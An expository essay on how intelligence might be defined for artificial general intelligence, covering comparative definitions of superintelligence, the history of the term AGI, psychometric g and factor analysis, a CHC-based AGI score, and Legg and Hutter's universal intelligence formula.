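# Defining intelligence for artificial general intelligence: general capacity, success across environments, or a hierarchy of concepts

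## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence is the quality, or set of qualities, by which people rate one mind above another at reasoning, learning and solving problems. Psychologists have tried to measure it in humans for more than a century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build it into machines since the middle of the twentieth century. Neither group has a standard definition. Two other terms depend on what intelligence means. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with broad cognitive ability at about the human level, though people use the term to mean quite different things. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

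Many people expect machines to surpass humans in intelligence, and some think they already have. These claims are neither true nor false until someone states what to measure, which humans to compare the machine with, and how to combine the results. Doing better on a single task is not enough, since a pocket calculator beats every living person at long division and nobody considers it intelligent for that.

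The way scores on different tasks are combined is easy to overlook, but it can determine who ranks higher. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a machine scores 100 at arithmetic, 90 at translation and 20 at tidying a kitchen, while a person scores 10, 60 and 90. With equal weights, the machine averages 70 and the person about 53. If the kitchen counts twice, the person wins, 62.5 to 57.5. The weights would stop affecting who ranks higher only if one dominated the other, meaning that it did at least as well on every task and better on some. The choice of human matters just as much, since a professional translator might score 95 where this person scored 60.

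### Agents, environments, tasks and benchmarks

Most of the definitions use the same few terms. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a mouse, or a chess program. Its environment is whatever it acts on and receives observations from. In formal work the environment also returns a reward, a number that records how well the agent is doing. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent, an observation is the current position, an action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A task is an environment plus a standard of success in it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems.

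Many claims about machine intelligence rest on benchmark scores, but Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes two ways these scores can mislead. A system whose training data happen to contain material from the test may outscore another system that is better at everything else. A score also depends on which cases the testers include. Chen imagines a lending program that predicts very well for Japanese men between 25 and 40, the people in its training data, but almost at random for a fifty-year-old American. The program would get top marks on a test that included only the first group.

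### Definitions that only compare

The best-known definitions of a machine beyond human intelligence avoid the problem of weights by requiring the machine to outperform humans by a very wide margin. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with every human, including the cleverest, and needs no weights because the machine must do better at every intellectual activity. Good does not say what makes an activity intellectual, or by how much the machine must surpass humans.

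He didn't need to for his own argument. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities, so an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines. That step works for any list of intellectual activities that includes machine design, whatever intelligence turns out to be.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar approach three decades later. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence runs on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. He ruled out companies and the scientific community because, although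 they can do things no individual can, he did not consider them intellects and thought they were worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A machine could therefore meet Bostrom's definition and still do less physics in a year than all the world's physicists combined.

"Practically every field" is a looser demand than Good's, so someone has to count the fields and decide which exceptions matter. "Smarter" also needs a definition. Both men compare performances without saying what intelligence is. This omission matters while machines are ahead in some fields and behind in others. It would do no harm if a machine beat every human at everything, since nobody would need a theory to see that the machine was smarter.

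### How the term AGI arose and drifted

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He used the term for AI systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work of a human intelligence in nearly any phase of industry or war. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain. He cared about whether they could replace humans in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

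The term caught on through a book title. Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin were naming a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. According to Goertzel (2011), *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. Goertzel had rejected "strong AI" partly because it implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed rude, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already given the phrase another meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

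Goertzel liked the new name because it echoed the general factor, or *g*, the single statistical factor that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He acknowledged that the name was flawed, because no real-world intelligence is ever totally general and, outside of very abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means.

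OpenAI's charter later defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Gubrud's idea of replacement, but applied to the economy instead of the army, and it doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform. The definition also matters commercially. Under an October 2025 deal described in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Microsoft keeps certain rights to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, and a panel of experts must verify the declaration.

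By September 2026, when OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent, the meaning of the term had shifted again. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who finds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or are wondering whether a machine is conscious. But a system's generality is separate from how well it performs. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything. Agüera y Arcas therefore thinks AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, won't call today's systems general, because he thinks a truly intelligent machine would learn more than a human from far less reading. The two could agree on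 every fact about these systems and still disagree about whether they are AGI, because Agüera y Arcas is judging breadth and Bach is judging how well a system learns.

Some have long suspected that people deliberately change what counts as intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued, as Scientific American reports, that whenever a machine acquires an ability once thought uniquely human, people downgrade the ability to mere mechanism. The usual example is chess, which was a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Hofstadter may be right about the motive, but there was also a legitimate reason to drop chess. People had taken it as a sign of wider ability because the two seemed to go together in humans, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A definition fixed in advance would help to show whether a revision was justified or made only to save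 face.

Some experts have thought the whole question too vague to pursue. When asked when human-level AI would come, Pat Hayes, a past president of the field's main American association, replied that he did not consider the question answerable. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), a post from a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, quotes Hayes and responds with the example of self-driving cars. In 1995 a car steered itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. Engineers never agreed on whether that was enough to count as a self-driving car, but the lack of a definition did not seem to slow them down.

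The analogy supports doing research before the definitions are settled, but not announcing results. "Self-driving cars have arrived" was true in 1995 on one reading and false on another, and "machines have surpassed humans" is ambiguous in the same way.

### Seventy definitions

The obvious remedy is to ask experts what they mean by intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The last group includes one by Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, a theorist of learning machines.

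Definitions of intelligence vary widely. Edwin Boring defined it as what intelligence tests measure. Marvin Minsky called it the ability to solve hard problems, and Roger Schank called it "getting better over time". Howard Gardner tied it to products that some culture values, so on his account it cannot be measured apart from a culture.

Legg and Hutter identified three features that recur in these definitions. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition, under which an agent is intelligent to the extent of its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't mention learning or understanding, which Legg and Hutter regard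 as implicit, since an agent without them would not succeed in many environments.

Legg and Hutter say that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, make the same claim in different words. This is plausible for some pairs but not for all. Anne Anastasi wrote that intelligence is a composite of several abilities, while Arthur Jensen wrote that it is one general factor running through all types of performance, and no charitable reading makes those two agree. The common features Legg and Hutter identify also fit AI researchers' definitions better than psychologists'. By a simple count, "goal" or "environment" appears in 12 of the 18 definitions from AI researchers and in only 8 of the 35 from psychologists, who more often describe capacities of a mind, such as judgement, abstraction or memory. Treating learning as "implicit" also makes it only a means to success, so a machine that succeeded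 everywhere without learning anything would count as no less intelligent. Someone who thinks learning is central to intelligence will not accept this as a summary of common ground. Legg and Hutter do concede that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct.

### Carnap's four tests

Even if no definition is correct, some may be better than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced this problem around 1950, when scholars were arguing about the meaning of "probability". He used the term "explication" for replacing a loose everyday concept with a sharper one that science can use. He offered four tests for judging whether one replacement is more satisfactory than its rivals, though he thought that asking whether a replacement is right or wrong "makes no good sense". The AI researcher Pei Wang applied these tests to intelligence in 2019, and Chen follows him.

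- Similarity to ordinary use. The new concept should fit most of the cases in which people used the old one. Nobody would accept a hundred-metre time as a measure of intelligence, however exact. But the fit can be loose. Zoologists did well to define "fish" so as to leave out whales, even though everyday speech had let them in.
- Exactness. The rules for using the concept should not allow two readings. Chen's example of a bad word is "memory": an engineer can add more of it to a computer, and the phrase makes no sense for a person.
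- Fruitfulness. The concept should figure in many general laws, as temperature does. Carnap thought that concepts which sort things into classes ("metal") usually yield less than concepts which compare them ("warmer"), and those less than concepts which assign a number. A number alone guarantees nothing, though. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and gave it up.
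- Simplicity. This is for breaking ties between definitions that do equally well on the rest.

Chen judges how fruitful a definition is by asking whether researchers have the resources to run the test it calls for, and whether those who do better on the test also do better outside it.

Every familiar definition of intelligence has problems. Chen finds that IQ scores have been very fruitful in research on humans, but they leave out infants, animals and anyone else who can't take the test, and researchers have already built AI specifically to solve IQ problems. "Solving complex problems" is simple and close to what AI developers actually measure, but no one can say exactly what "complex" means for both people and machines. Maximizing reward is difficult to use as a definition because no one can measure a person's inner rewards and compare them with a program's. Adaptation to the environment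 is too broad, since it includes even bacteria and viruses that infect several species. Efficiency of learning would make children more intelligent than adults. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions.

Chen also objects to learning efficiency because machines can take in hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. They would therefore count as far more intelligent than people, which contradicts the prevailing view. This argument calls for caution. When the question is whether machines surpass humans, we can't reject a definition because it implies that they do. The similarity test has to rest on cases that both sides accept. Chen also measures efficiency by time. Measured by the amount of experience they need, the same machines seem inefficient, which was Bach's complaint.

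Carnap concluded that scholars who disagreed about probability had two different concepts in mind, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also refer to different concepts that no broader one covers. Legg and Hutter work on the assumption that a single concept does cover the word's various uses.

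Four answers have most shaped the debate about AGI, and each has forerunners in the collection of seventy definitions. The first is that intelligence is a general capacity behind many abilities, one that, in Cyril Burt's phrase, "enters into everything the child says or does or thinks". The second, from Legg and Hutter, is success at goals across many environments, which they have expressed as a formula. The third is efficiency in learning new skills, meaning how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow expressed an early form of this idea as "the capacity to acquire capacity". The fourth is that intelligence consists of building concepts out of other concepts, in a hierarchy that goes down to perception or to primitive operations. The most similar definitions in the collection are those that put abstract thinking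 first.

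## Intelligence as a general capacity behind many abilities

Psychologists who measure intelligence start from the finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than most to be good at rotating shapes in the mind or repeating a string of digits backwards. The English psychologist Charles Spearman drew attention to this pattern in 1904, and researchers have found it repeatedly since.

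A correlation measures how strong such a tendency is. A correlation of 0 means that two scores show no tendency to rise together, and 1 means that they rise in perfect step. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between different cognitive abilities at about 0.45 to 0.50, and add that laypeople tend not to realize how closely abilities are related. If two tests correlate at 0.5, the best guess about someone who beats 98% of people on the first is that they will beat about 84% on the second, though many such people will score well above or below that.

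Spearman explained each score as a combination of two abilities, a general one that contributes to every test, which he called *g*, and one specific to that test.

### How factor analysis yields *g*

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods used to look for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated scores. In a simplified example, every pair among four tests correlates at 0.5, though real correlations would be less uniform.

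| | Vocabulary | Mental rotation | Digit recall | Number series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mental rotation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Digit recall | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Number series | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The simplest version of the method finds the weighted total of the four scores that accounts for as much of their variation as possible. Since all the correlations here are equal, the best weights are equal too, and the first factor is the average of the four scores. Its size is the sum of any row of the table, 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. The four tests have a total variance of 4 (1 each), so the first factor accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%. The other three factors account for 12.5% each. If the tests were unrelated, each of the four factors would account for 25%.

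The 62.5% slightly overstates the factor's share of the variance, because the average of the four tests includes what is peculiar to each test. If we count only what the tests share, each test has a correlation of about 0.71 with the factor, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and the factor accounts for half the variance. In real IQ tests, according to Gignac and Szodorai, the general factor typically accounts for 35% to 50%.

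Vocabulary correlates more closely with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, so psychologists group related tests into clusters between the single tests and *g*. The most widely used model of these clusters is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC. At the bottom are more than 80 narrow skills, such as induction and spelling out the sounds in a word. Above them are 16 or 17 broad abilities, depending on the version, including working memory, visual processing and fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior learning. At the top is *g*. The broad abilities correlate with one another at about 0.60 to 0.65. This hierarchy orders abilities by how many tests each one bears on and is unrelated to building concepts out of other concepts.

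Even researchers in this school disagree about the top level. John Carroll always thought a general factor plausible, while John Horn preferred to stop at a set of correlated broad abilities.

Even so, the case for taking *g* seriously is strong, and few ideas in psychology do as well on Carnap's test of fruitfulness. *g* predicts school results, occupation, income and even how long people live. Kovacs and Conway (2019) do not believe in a general mental ability, but they accept in *What Is IQ?* that different test batteries yield the same general factor if each covers enough broad abilities. *g* also correlates with performance on tasks that need almost no knowledge. In one, a person sees two vertical lines for a fraction of a second and must say which is longer. Typical adults need about 45 milliseconds, and people who need less time tend to do better on complex tests, with a correlation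 of about 0.5.

### What could produce the correlations

None of this shows what *g* is. Arthur Jensen, its best-known defender, considered it a mistake to call *g* a psychological process. *g* exists only as a pattern in the differences between people, so nobody could discover it by experimenting on themselves, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did to discover basic facts about memory. At least three mechanisms could produce the results in the table above.

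One explanation for the correlations between test scores is a single capacity that everyone has in some amount and uses on every test. Spearman proposed that this capacity was mental energy, and later psychologists have suggested processing speed, working memory and the efficiency of neurons. If each score is 0.71 times this capacity plus something specific to the test, every pair of tests will correlate at about 0.5.

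The second is overlap. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests could correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes, even if no process is general. Suppose there are four tests and eight independent, equally important processes. Four of the processes are each used by a different set of three tests, and the other four are each used by a different single test. Every test then uses four processes and shares two of them with each other test, so every pair of tests has a correlation of exactly 0.5. This produces the same table as before, although no process contributes to all four tests.

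Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised objections to Thomson's idea. Some very narrow tests correlate highly with *g*, though they ought to use few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are similar tasks, yet scores on them correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, but if abilities used overlapping processes, the harm should be more general.

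Kovacs and Conway have revised Thomson's idea to fit more of the evidence. They argue that the processes that overlap most are the executive ones, which keep a person's attention on the task. They also treat these processes as a bottleneck, whereas Thomson added the contributions of all processes together. A person who loses track of the question will fail whether it concerns words or shapes, but one who stays focused may still fail for lack of vocabulary. This explains why tests correlate more strongly among people of low ability than among people of high ability, which is hard to explain with a single capacity. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge that their description of the executive processes is still broad.

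Abilities could also help one another to grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, call this mutualism, and borrowed the mathematics from ecology. A better short-term memory helps a child to learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies make memory more efficient. Their model describes the growth of each ability *x* by an equation:

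$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + \frac{a_i x_i}{K_i}\sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,x_j$$

The first term is growth that slows as the ability approaches a ceiling, *K*, set by biology. The rate of this growth depends on *a*. The second term is the boost that ability *i* gets from all the others, and *M* is the strength of that boost. When growth stops, each ability's level equals its own ceiling plus whatever the others have added.

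Van der Maas and colleagues then ran three simulations, each of 1,000 people with 16 abilities. In the first, the abilities had independent ceilings and did not help one another, and their correlations were close to zero. In the second, the abilities still did not help one another, but their ceilings correlated at 0.5, as they would if a single capacity lay behind them. The final abilities also correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the data well. In the third, the ceilings were independent again, but each ability slightly helped every other one (*M* = 0.05). The correlations were again close to 0.5, and a single factor again fitted the data.

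With these numbers, each ability ends up proportional to its own ceiling plus a fifth of the sum of all 16 ceilings. All of a person's abilities therefore depend partly on this sum, but the ceilings in it are unrelated. One person may have a high total because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because nothing is especially weak. The result still holds if some abilities hinder each other, and if abilities help each other more within clusters, they form a hierarchy like that of CHC.

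The simulations prove that a single factor in the scores is not evidence of a single cause, though they don't prove that human intelligence develops this way. Kovacs and Conway compare *g* to socioeconomic status, which summarizes a person's income, education and social standing. High socioeconomic status doesn't cause a high income, and in their view high *g* doesn't cause high test scores either.

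For machines, what produces the general factor in human test scores matters more than the factor itself. If a single capacity produces it, a machine with more of that capacity should do better at nearly everything, and a few good tests would be enough to show this. If the factor comes from overlapping mental processes instead, a machine's high scores on those tests would not assure that it does well at other tasks, because it may use processes quite different from those of humans.

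### Intelligence, achievement and expertise

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence without taking a side on what causes *g*. They define it as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and cognition. For artificial intelligence, they replace perception and cognition with computation. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition, success at goals in a wide range of environments, similar to their own but faulty because it doesn't require the goals to be new to the agent.

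They argue that a test without novelty measures achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. Achievement is what someone has learned in a particular field through instruction or practice, such as the legal knowledge tested by a bar examination. Expertise is mastery gained through very long practice. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. In one experiment, a student called DD reached 68 after about 250 hours of practice and 106 after another 350. Nobody would infer from this that DD had become many times more intelligent. In another study, training people to remember digits did not even help them to remember letters.

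The same thing happens on a smaller scale with intelligence tests. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices has 36 puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of figures and picks the missing piece. People who took it three times, about 45 days apart, got roughly two more answers right on each repeat. Other researchers tracked eye movements and found that such gains came mostly from better test-taking strategies, with little improvement in reasoning. Publishers restrict access to many IQ tests for this reason.

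AI developers, by contrast, have often trained systems on the kind of problem used to test them. Gignac and Szodorai cite a review of systems built to solve Raven-style puzzles, in which the 60 items of the standard version, a complete test for a human, were considered too few to train on. Large language models may also have been trained on test questions by accident, the problem that Chen describes. A high score could then reflect achievement, and it would not mean the same thing as that score from a person who had never seen the questions.

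Gignac and Szodorai concluded in early 2024 that the evidence for artificial achievement and expertise was much stronger than the evidence for artificial intelligence. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, a system explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal without instructions. The distinction between intelligence and achievement or expertise is still useful, but the 2024 judgement needs updating, because we can no longer assume that a system that succeeds on a test has practised on it.

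Novelty is also harder to define than the definition of intelligence suggests. Gignac and Szodorai's example of a properly scored item asks for the meaning of the word "ambiguous", which nobody can answer without having learned it. Vocabulary is a fair test for people because few of them study for it, so differences in the words they know reflect differences in how well they learn. That inference does not hold for a language model trained on a large share of everything ever published.

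Since *g* is the variance that tests share across a population, they define AGI as the variance that tests share across AI systems. Preliminary factor analyses of language models have found some shared variance. Dogs and orangutans also show a general factor, so by analogy AGI in this sense could exist among quite weak systems. The definition is consistent but unusual, because it makes AGI a property of a population. Other researchers usually want to know whether a single machine could reach AGI, and under this definition none could.

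### Ten domains and a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to apply CHC, the psychologists' classification of abilities, to a single machine. The team of more than thirty includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC. The paper defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning breadth and depth of ability. It distinguishes this from economic value, on the grounds that an iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

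Hendrycks and colleagues start from the broad abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory but leave out the physical ones, because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their list with McGrew's earlier list of 16, which also contains smell, touch, the sense of movement and motor skill. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains worth 10 points each, for a perfect total of 100%, and split each domain into narrower abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. Graders then judge whether a system can do the tasks.

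| Domain (10 points each) | A task of the kind it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
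| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what was discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
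| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The results are uneven, which the totals don't show. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, the areas in which training on large amounts of text helps most. It got 28 of the other 70. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged" and consider the zero for storing long-term memories perhaps the most significant obstacle. Without such memory, a model has to relearn its circumstances in every conversation.

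Developers can work around this by giving a model a very long working memory, or by connecting it to a search engine so that it can look facts up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", since they use a strength to cover a weakness, and doubt that a long working memory can stand in for weeks of experience. Psychologists similarly take away people's notebooks before testing their memory. But a person's memory is clearly part of the person, while it is less clear where an AI system ends and its harness (the software around a model during a test) begins. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes a related gap in the definition, which doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

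Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks in general terms and do not tie the score to a fixed set of questions, so developers cannot simply train on the answers. To guard against contaminated tests, they advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. This makes the score less exact, and they accept that two graders may give the same system different totals.

The scores are also old. In August 2026, the website for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score belongs to a model that OpenAI has replaced several times, so it doesn't measure the current distance to AGI.

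### Do the weights mean anything?

Equal weights have odd consequences, such as giving 1 point each to moving a mouse pointer quickly and planning a sequence of actions. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90% overall and still be unable to form lasting memories, so they recommend publishing the whole profile.

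Other researchers have used the same psychological theory to build quite different overall scores. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five domains from CHC and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, because the body is important in human cognition. The other half is the average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A machine with perfect cognitive abilities but no body would score 50% on this measure, though it could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure.

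*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) challenges the use of an ordinary average because, in people, a severe deficit in one faculty usually impairs the whole person, so strength elsewhere should not fully make up for it. It proposes comparing averages that penalize weak domains to different degrees. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%. Averaging their square roots and squaring the result, which penalizes unevenness mildly, gives 49%. A geometric mean, which is based on the product of the scores, gives 0% because GPT-5 scored zero for memory.

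Psychologists have much less trouble with weights when they test people, because human broad abilities correlate so strongly that any two sensible sets of weights will put most people in nearly the same order. These positive correlations make it reasonable to sum up a person in one number. Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from CHC, but using that list doesn't make the abilities correlate in machines. A machine can be excellent at mathematics and unable to remember what happened the day before, so their total is not a measurement of *g*.

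Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test, which is more than a college degree guarantees. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reads 100% as the human level, as many readers will. But plenty of educated adults would lose some points on calculus, musical judgement or history. GPT-5 certainly fell short of the 100% standard, but the gap between it and an actual human may have been smaller than the gap between 57% and 100%.

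### What it would mean to surpass humans

The idea of a general capacity suggests that a machine surpasses humans by having more of what makes some people cleverer than others. This can be literally true only if *g* is a real capacity that the machine shares. If *g* is a summary of many abilities, a machine can surpass humans only on those abilities. Unless it is better at all of them, someone has to decide how much each ability counts in an overall comparison.

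The score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues measures whether a machine has reached the standard of a well-educated adult, so it can't show whether the machine exceeds that standard. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, and a machine that solved problems no mathematician could solve would also get 10. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, using a definition from Bostrom.

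IQ has no fixed maximum, but it only ranks people against each other. Test makers give the test to a large sample and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. If scores follow the bell curve that this scale assumes, about one person in 740 scores above 145, one in a billion above 190, and one in 76 billion above 200. Only about 8 billion people are alive, so an IQ of 300 would be meaningless as a rank among humans, and the scale has no other meaning. Because the zero point is arbitrary, we also couldn't say that a machine with an IQ of 200 was twice as intelligent as the average person.

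A ranking of people also leaves out abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost any healthy adult can remember having had a conversation yesterday, so a question about it would hardly separate one adult from another and would contribute almost nothing to *g*. IQ test designers therefore have no reason to include it. This was one of the things GPT-5 could not do, yet it could have scored very well on a conventional IQ test without anyone noticing the gap.

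We care about *g* mainly because performance on some tasks predicts performance on others, and far above the human range we also lose that reason. Even among people, the correlations weaken toward the top. Kovacs and Conway's bottleneck would explain this, because once attention no longer limits someone, their separate strengths and weaknesses remain. Nobody has data on minds beyond the most able humans. DD could remember 106 digits, far outside the normal range for memory span, but nobody could tell from this how well DD could reason, or even how many letters DD could remember.

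## Intelligence as success at goals across many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for an absolute measure of intelligence that would apply equally to a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot, because IQ only ranks people against each other. They had distilled other people's definitions into the statement that intelligence is the ability to reach goals across a wide range of environments. They gave each part of that statement a mathematical meaning, which produced a single number they call universal intelligence.

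### From a sentence to a formula

An examiner can tell a person the goal of a test, but a dog or a simple program would not understand. Legg and Hutter therefore use rewards, as animal trainers do. On each turn the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. The agent earns rewards for different things in different environments, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

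In one of their examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and gets a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing two is right 64% of the time and guessing one only 32%. Nobody tells the agent about the bias, so it has to detect it from the results and change its guess.

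The next problem is how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 on every turn. After 100 turns the explorer trails by 36 to 90, but after 1,000 turns it leads by 936 to 900. AI researchers usually settle such cases by discounting rewards more the later they arrive. With a discount of 5% per turn, a reward 100 turns away loses more than 99% of its value, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead. That may be enough for noughts and crosses, but any fixed horizon is too short for some other task. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a discount rate by including only environments whose total reward, over all time, can never exceed 1. Any preference for early or late rewards is then part of the environment. They call an agent's expected total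 reward in an environment its value there, *V*, which always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment that a computer could simulate. This includes environments with random events, such as coin flips, because a computer can work with their probabilities. It also includes the physical universe, as far as anyone knows. There are infinitely many such environments, so it is impossible to weight them all equally and add up the results, and some have to count for more than others.

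Legg and Hutter choose the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. IQ tests also depend on it. When asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of *k*, but it gives 58 next, which an examiner would mark wrong.

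Following Occam's razor can also turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" For the first 12 rounds, he gives the note to a player who says yes. In round 13, he shoots a player who says yes. An intelligent player who doesn't know this will have noticed the pattern by then and will say yes again, while a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. Yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. A measure of intelligence should therefore reward the correct use of the razor on average, which it will do if simple environments count for more than complex ones.

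They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K*, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A trillion random digits almost certainly have a very high *K*, because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. The *K* of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends on the computer that runs the program, so the definition has to name one, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, from 1/2 at a *K* of 1 to 1/4 at a *K* of 2 and about a thousandth at a *K* of 10.

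An agent's universal intelligence is its value in every environment, multiplied by the weight of that environment and added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all computable environments with bounded reward. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score, Υ (upsilon), is also between 0 and 1.

The weights reflect an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. A very complex environment would be easy if every action earned the full reward, because even an agent that did nothing would succeed.

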